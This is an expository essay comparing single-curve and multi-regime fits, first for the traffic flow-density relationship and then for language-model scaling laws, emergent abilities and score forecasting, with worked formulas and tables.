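*Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* calls three-regime fits consistent with Kerner's theory because they include a transitional regime. The resemblance is loose, since a three-regime fit still gives a single speed for each density. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing questioned the need for Kerner's third phase in 2010, arguing that two-phase models with an ordinary fundamental diagram can reproduce the observed congestion patterns.

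### The case for a continuous curve

Gordon Newell and Carlos Daganzo popularised a simpler alternative, a triangle made of two straight lines that meet at capacity:

$$q = \min\left[\,v_f k,\; w(k_j - k)\,\right]$$

Here *w* is the speed at which disturbances travel backward through a queue. For the road used earlier to illustrate Greenshields's model, with a free-flow speed of 100 km/h and a jam density of 130 vehicles per kilometre, setting *w* to 20 km/h gives a capacity of 2,167 vehicles an hour at a density of 21.7. Greenshields's parabola gave 3,250 at a density of 65. The triangle is still a two-regime model, but its slope changes at the break without a shift in level, so accepting two regimes doesn't require accepting Edie's jump.

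It also has a behavioural explanation, which Banks proposed in 1989 after finding this inverted-V shape in data from San Diego. Below a certain speed, drivers keep a constant time gap *T* behind the vehicle ahead. If each stationary vehicle takes up a length *L*, the spacing is *L* + *vT*, so

$$k = \frac{1}{L + vT} \quad\text{and}\quad q = kv = \frac{1 - kL}{T},$$

which is a straight line in *k*. Once drivers reach the speed they want, they stop responding to spacing, and the other line takes over. In the example above, *L* is 7.7 metres and *T* about 1.4 seconds.

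The Toronto group also favoured the inverted V. Koshi and colleagues had argued in 1983 for a mirror-image Greek lambda (λ), in which the free-flow line continues above the point where the congested line joins it. The two shapes differ only near capacity, where free-flowing traffic is least stable and observations are hardest to interpret.

Averaging can make a continuous curve look discontinuous. Suppose traffic follows the triangle exactly, and a queue clears past a detector halfway through a five-minute interval. In the first half, density is 60 and flow is 1,400 vehicles an hour. In the second half, density is 10 and flow is 1,000. The detector records an average density of 35 and an average flow of 1,200, which is 700 below the 1,900 that the triangle gives at that density. Mixtures of free-flowing and queued traffic always fall below the triangle, and their average density is often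 near the capacity point, where Edie's model has its jump.

Michael Cassidy tested this explanation in 1998 by keeping only periods when traffic was nearly stationary, with steady flow and average speed. Much of the scatter disappeared, and the remaining observations followed well-defined relations. Del Castillo and Benítez had also isolated stationary periods in *On the functional form of the speed-density relationship-II* (1995), and they obtained excellent fits with smooth curves except at the left-lane detectors.

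This is good evidence that much of the disorder in traffic data comes from how people average the data, but it is weaker evidence against a jump. Choosing stationary periods removes the transitions, and traffic is rarely stationary for long at the highest flows. A clean relation on each side of capacity does not by itself show that the two sides meet.

Differences in driving conditions can also produce an apparent jump. TU Delft reports that rain cuts the capacity of a road with dense asphalt to 91% of its ideal value, and rain and darkness together to 88%. If an analyst's congested observations came mostly from wet winter evenings and the free-flowing ones from dry days, the fitted curves could differ by around 10% with no change of regime. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* criticises even a data-driven method of finding breaks for ignoring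 similar confounding.

In *Comparison of Traffic Flow Models with Real Traffic Data*, Romanowska and Jamroz (2021) compared 17 models using three years of records covering 37.5 million vehicles on an expressway in Gdańsk, Poland. They excluded data affected by bad weather, darkness or accidents. S-shaped single curves performed best overall, but those that met all the conditions underestimated the maximum flow and the speed at which it occurs. Smulders's and Wu's continuous two-regime models had fairly small errors and could compete with the S-shaped curves if simplicity wasn't a priority, but the triangular model performed badly.

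Romanowska and Jamroz excluded Edie's model before scoring because they required both regimes to give the same capacity and the same speed at capacity, which rules out every discontinuous model. This requirement is reasonable for a highway manual, which needs one capacity for each road, but it doesn't test whether the jump exists. The data also included little congestion, with only about 3,000 of nearly 110,000 five-minute intervals at densities above 20. The study averaged speeds within each narrow band of density, and where a road has two possible speeds at one density, that average can fall between them.

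One response is to use a set-valued diagram, which gives a range of flows for each density instead of a single value. Chow, Li and Gkiotsalitis (2015) proposed this in *Specifications of fundamental diagrams for dynamic traffic modeling*. Using fine-grained detector data, they had difficulty describing congestion on London's M25 motorway with any single-valued diagram. A set-valued diagram suits a controller that must cope with whatever flow occurs, and it avoids treating scatter as error. But a wide range can fit almost any data, and it doesn't distinguish a random mixture of drivers from two separate states with a gap between them.

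### Repeated breakdowns and a physical cause

Engineers can measure capacity drop without a fundamental diagram. They count the vehicles leaving a bottleneck before a queue forms behind it, and again while the queue is discharging. They don't need to estimate density, use a formula or choose a break, though they still have to determine when the queue began. They can also repeat the measurement on other days, in similar weather and with many of the same commuters.

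Cassidy and Bertini did this at two bottlenecks in and near Toronto. In 1999 they reported that the average flow out of a queue could be 10% lower than the flow just before the queue formed. Averaging across a transition can't explain that result, because they compared flows on either side of the transition. The result is consistent with Cassidy's earlier finding, because traffic can follow an orderly relation within each regime and still lose capacity when it moves from one to the other. The loss is about half the size of the jump in May's textbook fit, which suggests Edie was right about the drop but the fitted curves can exaggerate it.

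Theorists have also tried to explain such measurements. One possible cause is that drivers leave longer gaps after a slowdown, as in Wu's model. Another is lane changing. Laval and Daganzo proposed in 2006 that a slow vehicle moving into a faster lane opens a space ahead of it that it can't accelerate quickly enough to fill.

A third line of work concerns instability. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows until vehicles stop. *Capacity drop induced by stability modifications in stochastic dynamic systems* (2025) connects capacity drop to changes in stability, using a model that includes the randomness of real traffic. The paper traces the idea that instability triggers congestion to Bando and Kerner.

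An unstable system can jump even if one formula governs it throughout. Navin suggested in 1986 that traffic behaves like a cusp catastrophe, a mathematical surface on which one variable can leap while the others change smoothly. A slice through such a surface is

$$x^3 - 3x = c.$$

If *c* rises slowly from a low value, *x* rises gradually to −1, which it reaches when *c* is 2. That branch of solutions ends there, and *x* jumps to 2. When *c* falls again, *x* declines smoothly to 1 and jumps down to −2 only when *c* reaches −2. The equation and its parameters never change, yet *x* has both a jump and hysteresis. In Navin's proposal, speed is the variable that jumps.

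So the jump can be real without requiring a separate formula for each regime. *Unraveling stochastic fundamental diagrams considering empirical knowledge* notes that recent single- and multi-regime models already fit observations well at all densities, but are weaker at describing traffic that isn't in a steady state. A better fit to the same data would do little to fix that weakness.

Knowing what causes a change lets engineers act before it happens. If capacity falls only after a queue forms, traffic lights on the entrance ramps can hold vehicles back and delay or prevent the queue. In TU Delft's example, the lights keep the flow below about 2,200 vehicles an hour per lane so that the lower discharge capacity rarely applies. In practice, the gains are smaller than one would expect from this reasoning.

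## Loss against training compute

The loss of language models is the case where a single smooth curve has done best. Developers train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one: 0.69 for a probability of 50%, and 2.3 for 10%. If a model has *N* parameters (adjustable values) and trains on *D* tokens, the training compute is roughly

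$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Scaling laws forecast the loss, and developers also use them to make this choice.

### Kaplan's straight lines

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and training time were ample, loss followed a power law in model size:

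$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for optimally spent compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Doubling a model's size cuts its loss by 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. On logarithmic axes, the compute trend was straight over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of a bend at the high-compute end. The trend had a lump at the low-compute end, where one-layer networks gave way to two-layer ones, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit.

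They also estimated where their laws would have to fail. They recommended increasing model size as *C* to the power 0.73, which leaves data to grow only as *C* to the power 0.27. At that rate, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

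### Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to all of them:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text isn't fully predictable. The other terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. Kaplan's compute law has no floor like *E*, so it stays straight on logarithmic axes while Hoffmann's curve flattens. A forecaster who expected a straight line could mistake that flattening for a change of regime.

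Minimising the formula for a fixed budget gives the best model size:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponent is about 0.46. Two other methods, which didn't use the formula, gave 0.50 and 0.49. All three values imply that developers should increase model size and training data at about the same rate.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters. The formula gives these losses:

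| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 and its extra training text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and on most other tests. But it also had a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

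"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports a more direct comparison at 10²¹ operations, where Kaplan's law recommended 4.68 billion parameters and the paper's own law recommended 2.86 billion. Of two models trained close to these sizes, the smaller had the lower final loss. The gap between the recommendations grows with compute. Extrapolating from these sizes to Chinchilla's budget, with an exponent of 0.73 for Kaplan's law and 0.50 for the paper's, gives about 490 billion and 69 billion parameters, a sevenfold difference.

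The failure that Kaplan and colleagues expected also came from this exponent. Their rule for avoiding overfitting (fitting the training text at the expense of new text) was that data should grow as *N* to the power 0.74. If *N* grows as *C* to the power 0.50, the rule requires data to grow as *C* to the power 0.37. Under that allocation data grows faster than this, as *C* to the power 0.50, so the conflict disappears.

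### A change of regime or a flaw in the experiments?

Later work suggests that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents differ because of flaws in the experiments. Separate regimes for small and large models were another possible explanation, since most of Hoffmann's models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the position of each token, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song estimated how many parameters this omits:

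$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

Here *N* excludes embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of all parameters when *N* is 1 million, half when it is 10 million, and under 5% when it is 1 billion. Leaving them out therefore distorts the parameter counts of small models far more than those of large ones.

Pearce and Song then used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, counting parameters as Kaplan did. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published values they used in the formula. They also trained five tiny models. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

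With Kaplan's parameter count, the relation between compute and the best model size has a break. Pearce and Song's equations give a local exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models, which rises to about 0.98 at around 2 million parameters and then falls toward 0.51 for large models. A two-regime fit to that curve would have forecast better than Kaplan's single line, but anyone who counted every parameter could have used a single line.

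Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the same question with over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then corrected the method one step at a time:

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
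| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are near 0.88, the figure Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, is still rising. Kaplan's runs all had a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens. For many small models, this was longer than the best length for the entire training run, so they needed extra text to finish warmup.

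Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that gradually lowering the learning rate later in training affected the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that this decay had little effect on it, and their final setup matched Hoffmann's result without any decay.

These flaws matter less as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup takes up less of the run, and large models are less sensitive to tuning, so the flaws could look like a separate regime for small models. Traffic engineers had a similar problem when they used the wrong average speed, which distorted their density estimates most in congestion.

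Porian and colleagues also fitted the loss with a power law with a floor. The fit extrapolated well for the tuned runs and poorly for the others, so poor tuning can bend an otherwise predictable curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this, finding that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune carefully, though it advises caution in extrapolating them.

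A slight bend remains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best runs, and the lines differed. This suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be even smaller than their law recommends. They left this for future work.

### Getting the parameters right

The published values in Hoffmann's formula were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions in a published chart and refitted the formula:

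$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Hoffmann's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The reported uncertainty was also implausibly small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs.

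The old values imply that developers should use roughly 70 tokens per parameter, and the new ones about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. The refit also raises Chinchilla's predicted loss to 1.974 and Gopher's to 2.000, cutting the gap between them by more than half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with compute:

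$$\frac{D_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{opt}}} \propto C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters stays the same as compute grows. When compute grows 10,000-fold, the ratio more than doubles with Hoffmann's unrounded values but falls by about a fifth with the refitted ones. So small errors in the fitted exponents can produce a spurious trend even when the formula is correct.

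Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five points with unusually high losses. All five came from large models trained on very little text, where the formula seems to fail. The single curve fits well partly because the researchers excluded these points, as with Kaplan's one-layer networks.

### Recent tests outside the fitted range

The longest extrapolation among the recent tests comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a single law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and predicts the losses of five larger models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the worst 0.66%. These models learn from particle data rather than text, but extrapolating over two orders of magnitude of compute is a much harder test than most AI trends are ever given.

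*Skaling* (2026) compares single and separate fits more directly. It fits several laws to low-compute language-model runs and tests them on 112 high-compute ones, grouped by whether the model had too little training, about the right amount, or too much. Hoffmann's formula had the largest error of all the laws, 3.5%, on the models with about the right amount. A forecaster could have taken this as a reason to fit each group separately.

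*Skaling* made that unnecessary with a better single formula, which combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked model size and data. Kaplan's formula puts size and data inside one bracket, so the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, whereas Hoffmann's adds a separate penalty for each. The new formula's average error was 0.60%, just over a quarter of the error with Hoffmann's, and it stayed below 0.9% in every group.

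Separate power laws for each ratio of tokens to parameters beat it only near the optimum, by 0.77% to 0.88%. They are also less useful, because a law for one fixed ratio can't help a developer choose the ratio.

Different training recipes need scaling laws with different parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies a recipe in which the model gains parameters during training. When a law fitted to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations was extrapolated to a run with eight times the compute of the largest fitted run, the actual loss was slightly lower than predicted. The recipe's advantage over standard training, measured as a compute multiplier, was 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations. The fitted laws imply a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, but no run has tested this.

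The new recipe therefore changes the slope, whereas switching to a better dataset multiplied performance by a roughly constant factor, which is a level shift on a logarithmic scale. A developer who knows when the recipe changed can fit each recipe separately without searching for the break. Someone who sees only the best loss each year would see a mixture of recipes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

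### Smoothly broken power laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a compromise, a single smooth formula made of several power-law segments. With one break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here *y* is the loss or another measure of performance, and *x* is compute, size or data. The constant *a* is the value that *y* approaches as *x* grows without limit, and *b* sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, once *a* is subtracted, the line falls with slope *c*₀ before the break at *d*, and *c*₁ is the change in slope. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with its own *d*, *c* and *f*.

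When *x* is far below *d*, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When *x* is far above *d*, the bracket is close to (*x*/*d*) to the power −*c*₁, so the total slope becomes *c*₀ + *c*₁. When *x* equals *d*, half of the change in slope has happened.

The constant *f* controls how sharp the break is. The slope goes from 10% to 90% of its total change while *x* grows by a factor of 81 to the power *f*. That factor is 81 when *f* is 1, 1.6 when *f* is 0.1, and less than 1.05 when *f* is 0.01. A break as sharp as the last would look like a corner on most charts.

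The broken law blurs the distinction between single- and multi-regime fits because it is one formula, but each break adds three parameters, as many as a separate level, slope and date would. Its slope can change abruptly, but the curve can't jump as it does in Edie's traffic model. Two breaks close together could imitate a jump, much as the steep middle line did in the three-regime traffic model.

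Caballero and colleagues compared the broken law with four simpler formulas by fitting each to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. The broken law predicted best on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The runner-up predicted best on 14% of the image tasks and 10% of the language tasks. Most of these series measured task error, which can bend in ways that loss rarely does.

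The results were much closer on the five series that recorded language-model loss. The broken law had the lowest error on three of them, and its error was at most 0.1% on all five. An ordinary power law with a floor was off by at most 0.17%, and without the floor, it was off by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor therefore removed most of the error, and allowing a break improved the forecasts only a little.

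In most of these tests, the fitted points already included the region around the break. To see how much of that region a forecaster needs, Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed points up to about 415 examples, almost at the break.

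They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. The formula can describe a break that has already begun, but the data may show no sign of a later one. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that produce a single best curve, including broken laws. Such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and a Bayesian forecast can at least give a range.

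### Running short of fresh data

A developer can foresee one break in the loss curve. Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new, and once a developer has used all the suitable text, further training has to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to cover repetition. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains the idea in terms of effective data. If each pass through *U* unique tokens is worth a fraction δ less than the one before, then *k* passes are worth

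$$D' = U\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^k}{\delta}$$

tokens of fresh text. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass keeps 75% of the value of the previous one. Four passes are then worth 2.7 times the original data, ten passes 3.8 times, and unlimited passes only 4 times.

With 100 billion unique tokens, this has the following effect on the data term in the refitted version of Hoffmann's formula:

| Training text | Effective tokens | Data term |
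|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, one pass | 100 billion | 0.197 |
| 100 billion tokens, ten passes | 377 billion | 0.121 |
| 100 billion tokens, unlimited passes | 400 billion | 0.119 |
| 1 trillion fresh tokens, one pass | 1 trillion | 0.085 |

The loss of a model of fixed size, plotted against compute, would follow one curve while the training text was new and then level off early, so a forecaster might fit two regimes to it. The same losses lie on a single curve when plotted against effective data. The extra parameter δ makes a second regime unnecessary. Because δ describes a cause of the bend, a developer who knows how much text is left can predict the bend before reaching it, though δ still has to be estimated from runs that repeat data.

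*InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for both text quality and repetition. Its law, fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, remained accurate up to 7 billion parameters and for a data mixture not used in the fit. A traditional power law fitted to the same models underestimated the loss at high compute, as one would expect if some later tokens were less useful.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also proposes a formula meant to cover several conditions, and refits it to five published sets of runs, which include compute-optimal training, repeated data, and models trained on up to 640 tokens per parameter. Refitting lets the parameters differ between sets, so this is a multi-regime fit with a shared formula by the definition used here.

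### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. Developers usually measure progress at this stage by the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. There is no reason to expect a power law for loss to apply here, and for several years developers had no comparable formula for this stage.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

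$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the initial pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain when compute reaches *C*_mid, and a larger *B* makes the climb steeper. Progress is slow, then fast, then slow again, but one set of parameters covers all three stages. Khatri and colleagues found this curve more stable than a power law.

The experiments took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and measured pass rates on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training. In the longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

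These out-of-sample tests are easier than the 113-fold extrapolation in particle physics, because they predict the rest of a run from its beginning and cover only a twofold or threefold increase in compute. A curve also changes slowly near its ceiling, so even a poor formula might predict it closely there. If *B* were 1, a run at ten times *C*_mid would have made 91% of its total gain, and doubling the compute would bring it to 95%. The result for the larger model is more persuasive because it extrapolates nearly threefold.

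Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because the fits were more stable without them. Their predictions held for stable recipes, but some variants became unstable beyond about 4,000 hours, a kind of break that an S-curve can't represent.

Different recipes had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while other choices mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A recipe that leads at small budgets can therefore fall behind at large ones, and a developer who compares only early scores may pick the wrong one. Fitting a separate curve to each recipe can help the developer notice this before starting the longest runs.

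The rules for allocating compute don't carry over from text prediction either. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits an allocation rule for reinforcement learning on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using up to eight units of compute, then tests it on a model with 14 billion parameters and 32 units. The fitted allocation reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 47.3% for one adapted from Hoffmann's law and 42.9% for a naive one. The test covered a single point, repeated three times, but the 4-point gap between the fitted allocation and the Hoffmann-based one was well outside the reported spread of about 1.5 points.

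## Task scores against scale: sudden jumps or smooth curves

Most people want to know whether a model can add, pass an exam or write working code, not what its loss is. Scores on these tasks often don't change as smoothly with scale as loss does, so a developer could forecast the next model's loss almost perfectly and still not know whether it will add correctly.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

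Wei, Tay and colleagues collected the best-known examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On each task, scores stayed near chance as training compute grew, then rose well above it. The table gives the first model in a series to beat chance.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
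|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word keeps its meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

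When task scores stay flat and then jump, extending the flat part gives a bad forecast. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, and its developers suspected the architecture and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

The threshold also depends on the model. LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations for the 3-digit sums, over four times as many as GPT-3. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this. A break fitted to one family of models can therefore be in the wrong place for another.

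The data points were also far apart. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap in compute. With a gap that wide, readers can't tell a jump from a steady climb. Greenshields had the same problem because he had only one data point from congested traffic.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers score answers creates the jumps. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a model gets all *n* tokens right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For an answer of ten tokens:

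| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.599 |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer rises from 0.11 to 0.60. At 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test even if its accuracy per token has been improving all along.

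When a task requires longer answers, scores visibly rise only at larger scale. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that if the error on each part of an answer shrinks as scale to the power −α, a *k*-part answer needs *k*^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part answer to reach the same score. If α is 0.5, a ten-part answer would need 100 times the scale. In the paper's experiments, scores jumped on multi-part answers but rose gradually on single-part ones. GPT-3 models also needed larger scale to succeed at longer sums, which fits this pattern.

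Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition. Under exact match, scores jumped with scale when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

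"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the model rates the correct option most likely. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those scores. The paper's direct comparison is more useful. The jumps disappeared when it rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities.

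Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models. In one type of model, the error in reconstructing pictures shrank smoothly as the model grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. This shows that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the published examples were mirages.

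### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the scores on all three still jumped. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes such results as a sign that some abilities may be truly emergent. However, some partial-credit measures also have thresholds. BLEU, for example, counts matching word sequences, but it gives zero to an answer with no matching four-word sequence, even if shorter ones match. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU changed sharply when the error per token changed only slightly.

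There is better evidence in Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies along the way, and plotted scores on 12 data sets against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight data sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Counting the score *S* from chance, this gives

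$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where η is the threshold and *f* rises as the loss *L* falls. This is a two-regime fit whose break is mainly a change of slope. Because loss falls smoothly with compute, a threshold in loss is also a threshold in compute.

To rule out an effect of scoring, Du and colleagues rescored two of the four data sets, both multiple-choice exams. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

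$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model that is often confident and wrong can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. So a smooth Brier curve, like the one for LaMDA, doesn't prove that the ability itself was growing smoothly.

The shared threshold is less striking than it sounds, because two of the four data sets are the GSM8K mathematics problems and their Chinese translation, and the other two are similar exams in English and Chinese. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models. Still, the continuous scores make rounding an unlikely explanation for the flat stretch.

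Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets things like a model's starting values. The results fall into two clusters even when measured by a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If larger models are more likely to land in the better cluster, a chart with one run at each size may show a jump even though the odds change gradually.

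A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out real jumps in ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the hypothesis that models learn many separate skills, each abruptly, and that their combined effect on loss looks smooth. If a model learned 1,000 equally important skills at different times, each would account for only 0.1% of the total fall in loss. A step that small would go unnoticed in the loss curve, but the score on a task that needs that skill could jump from zero.

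### Forecasting a score in two steps

Many forecasters try to get around the jumps by predicting loss first. They fit a power law from compute to loss, then an S-curve from loss to score:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

*L*₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50%, and a larger *k* makes the curve steeper. For multiple-choice tests, forecasters also adjust for guessing.

Meta used this method for Llama 3, first relating compute to the model's loss on the correct choice and then relating that loss to accuracy on multiple-choice tests, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 more directly, by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, using models with up to 1,000 times less compute. The average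 followed a predictable trend, although performance on some individual problems fell with scale before rising, or rose before falling.

Taking logarithms helps because it undoes the compounding in the ten-token example. A model with loss ℓ on each token gets all *n* tokens right with probability *e* to the power −*n*ℓ, so

$$-\ln Q = n\ell,$$

where *Q* is the exact-match score. If the loss follows a power law in compute, −ln *Q* does too, with the same exponent. A score that seems to leap on an ordinary scale then needs only one regime.

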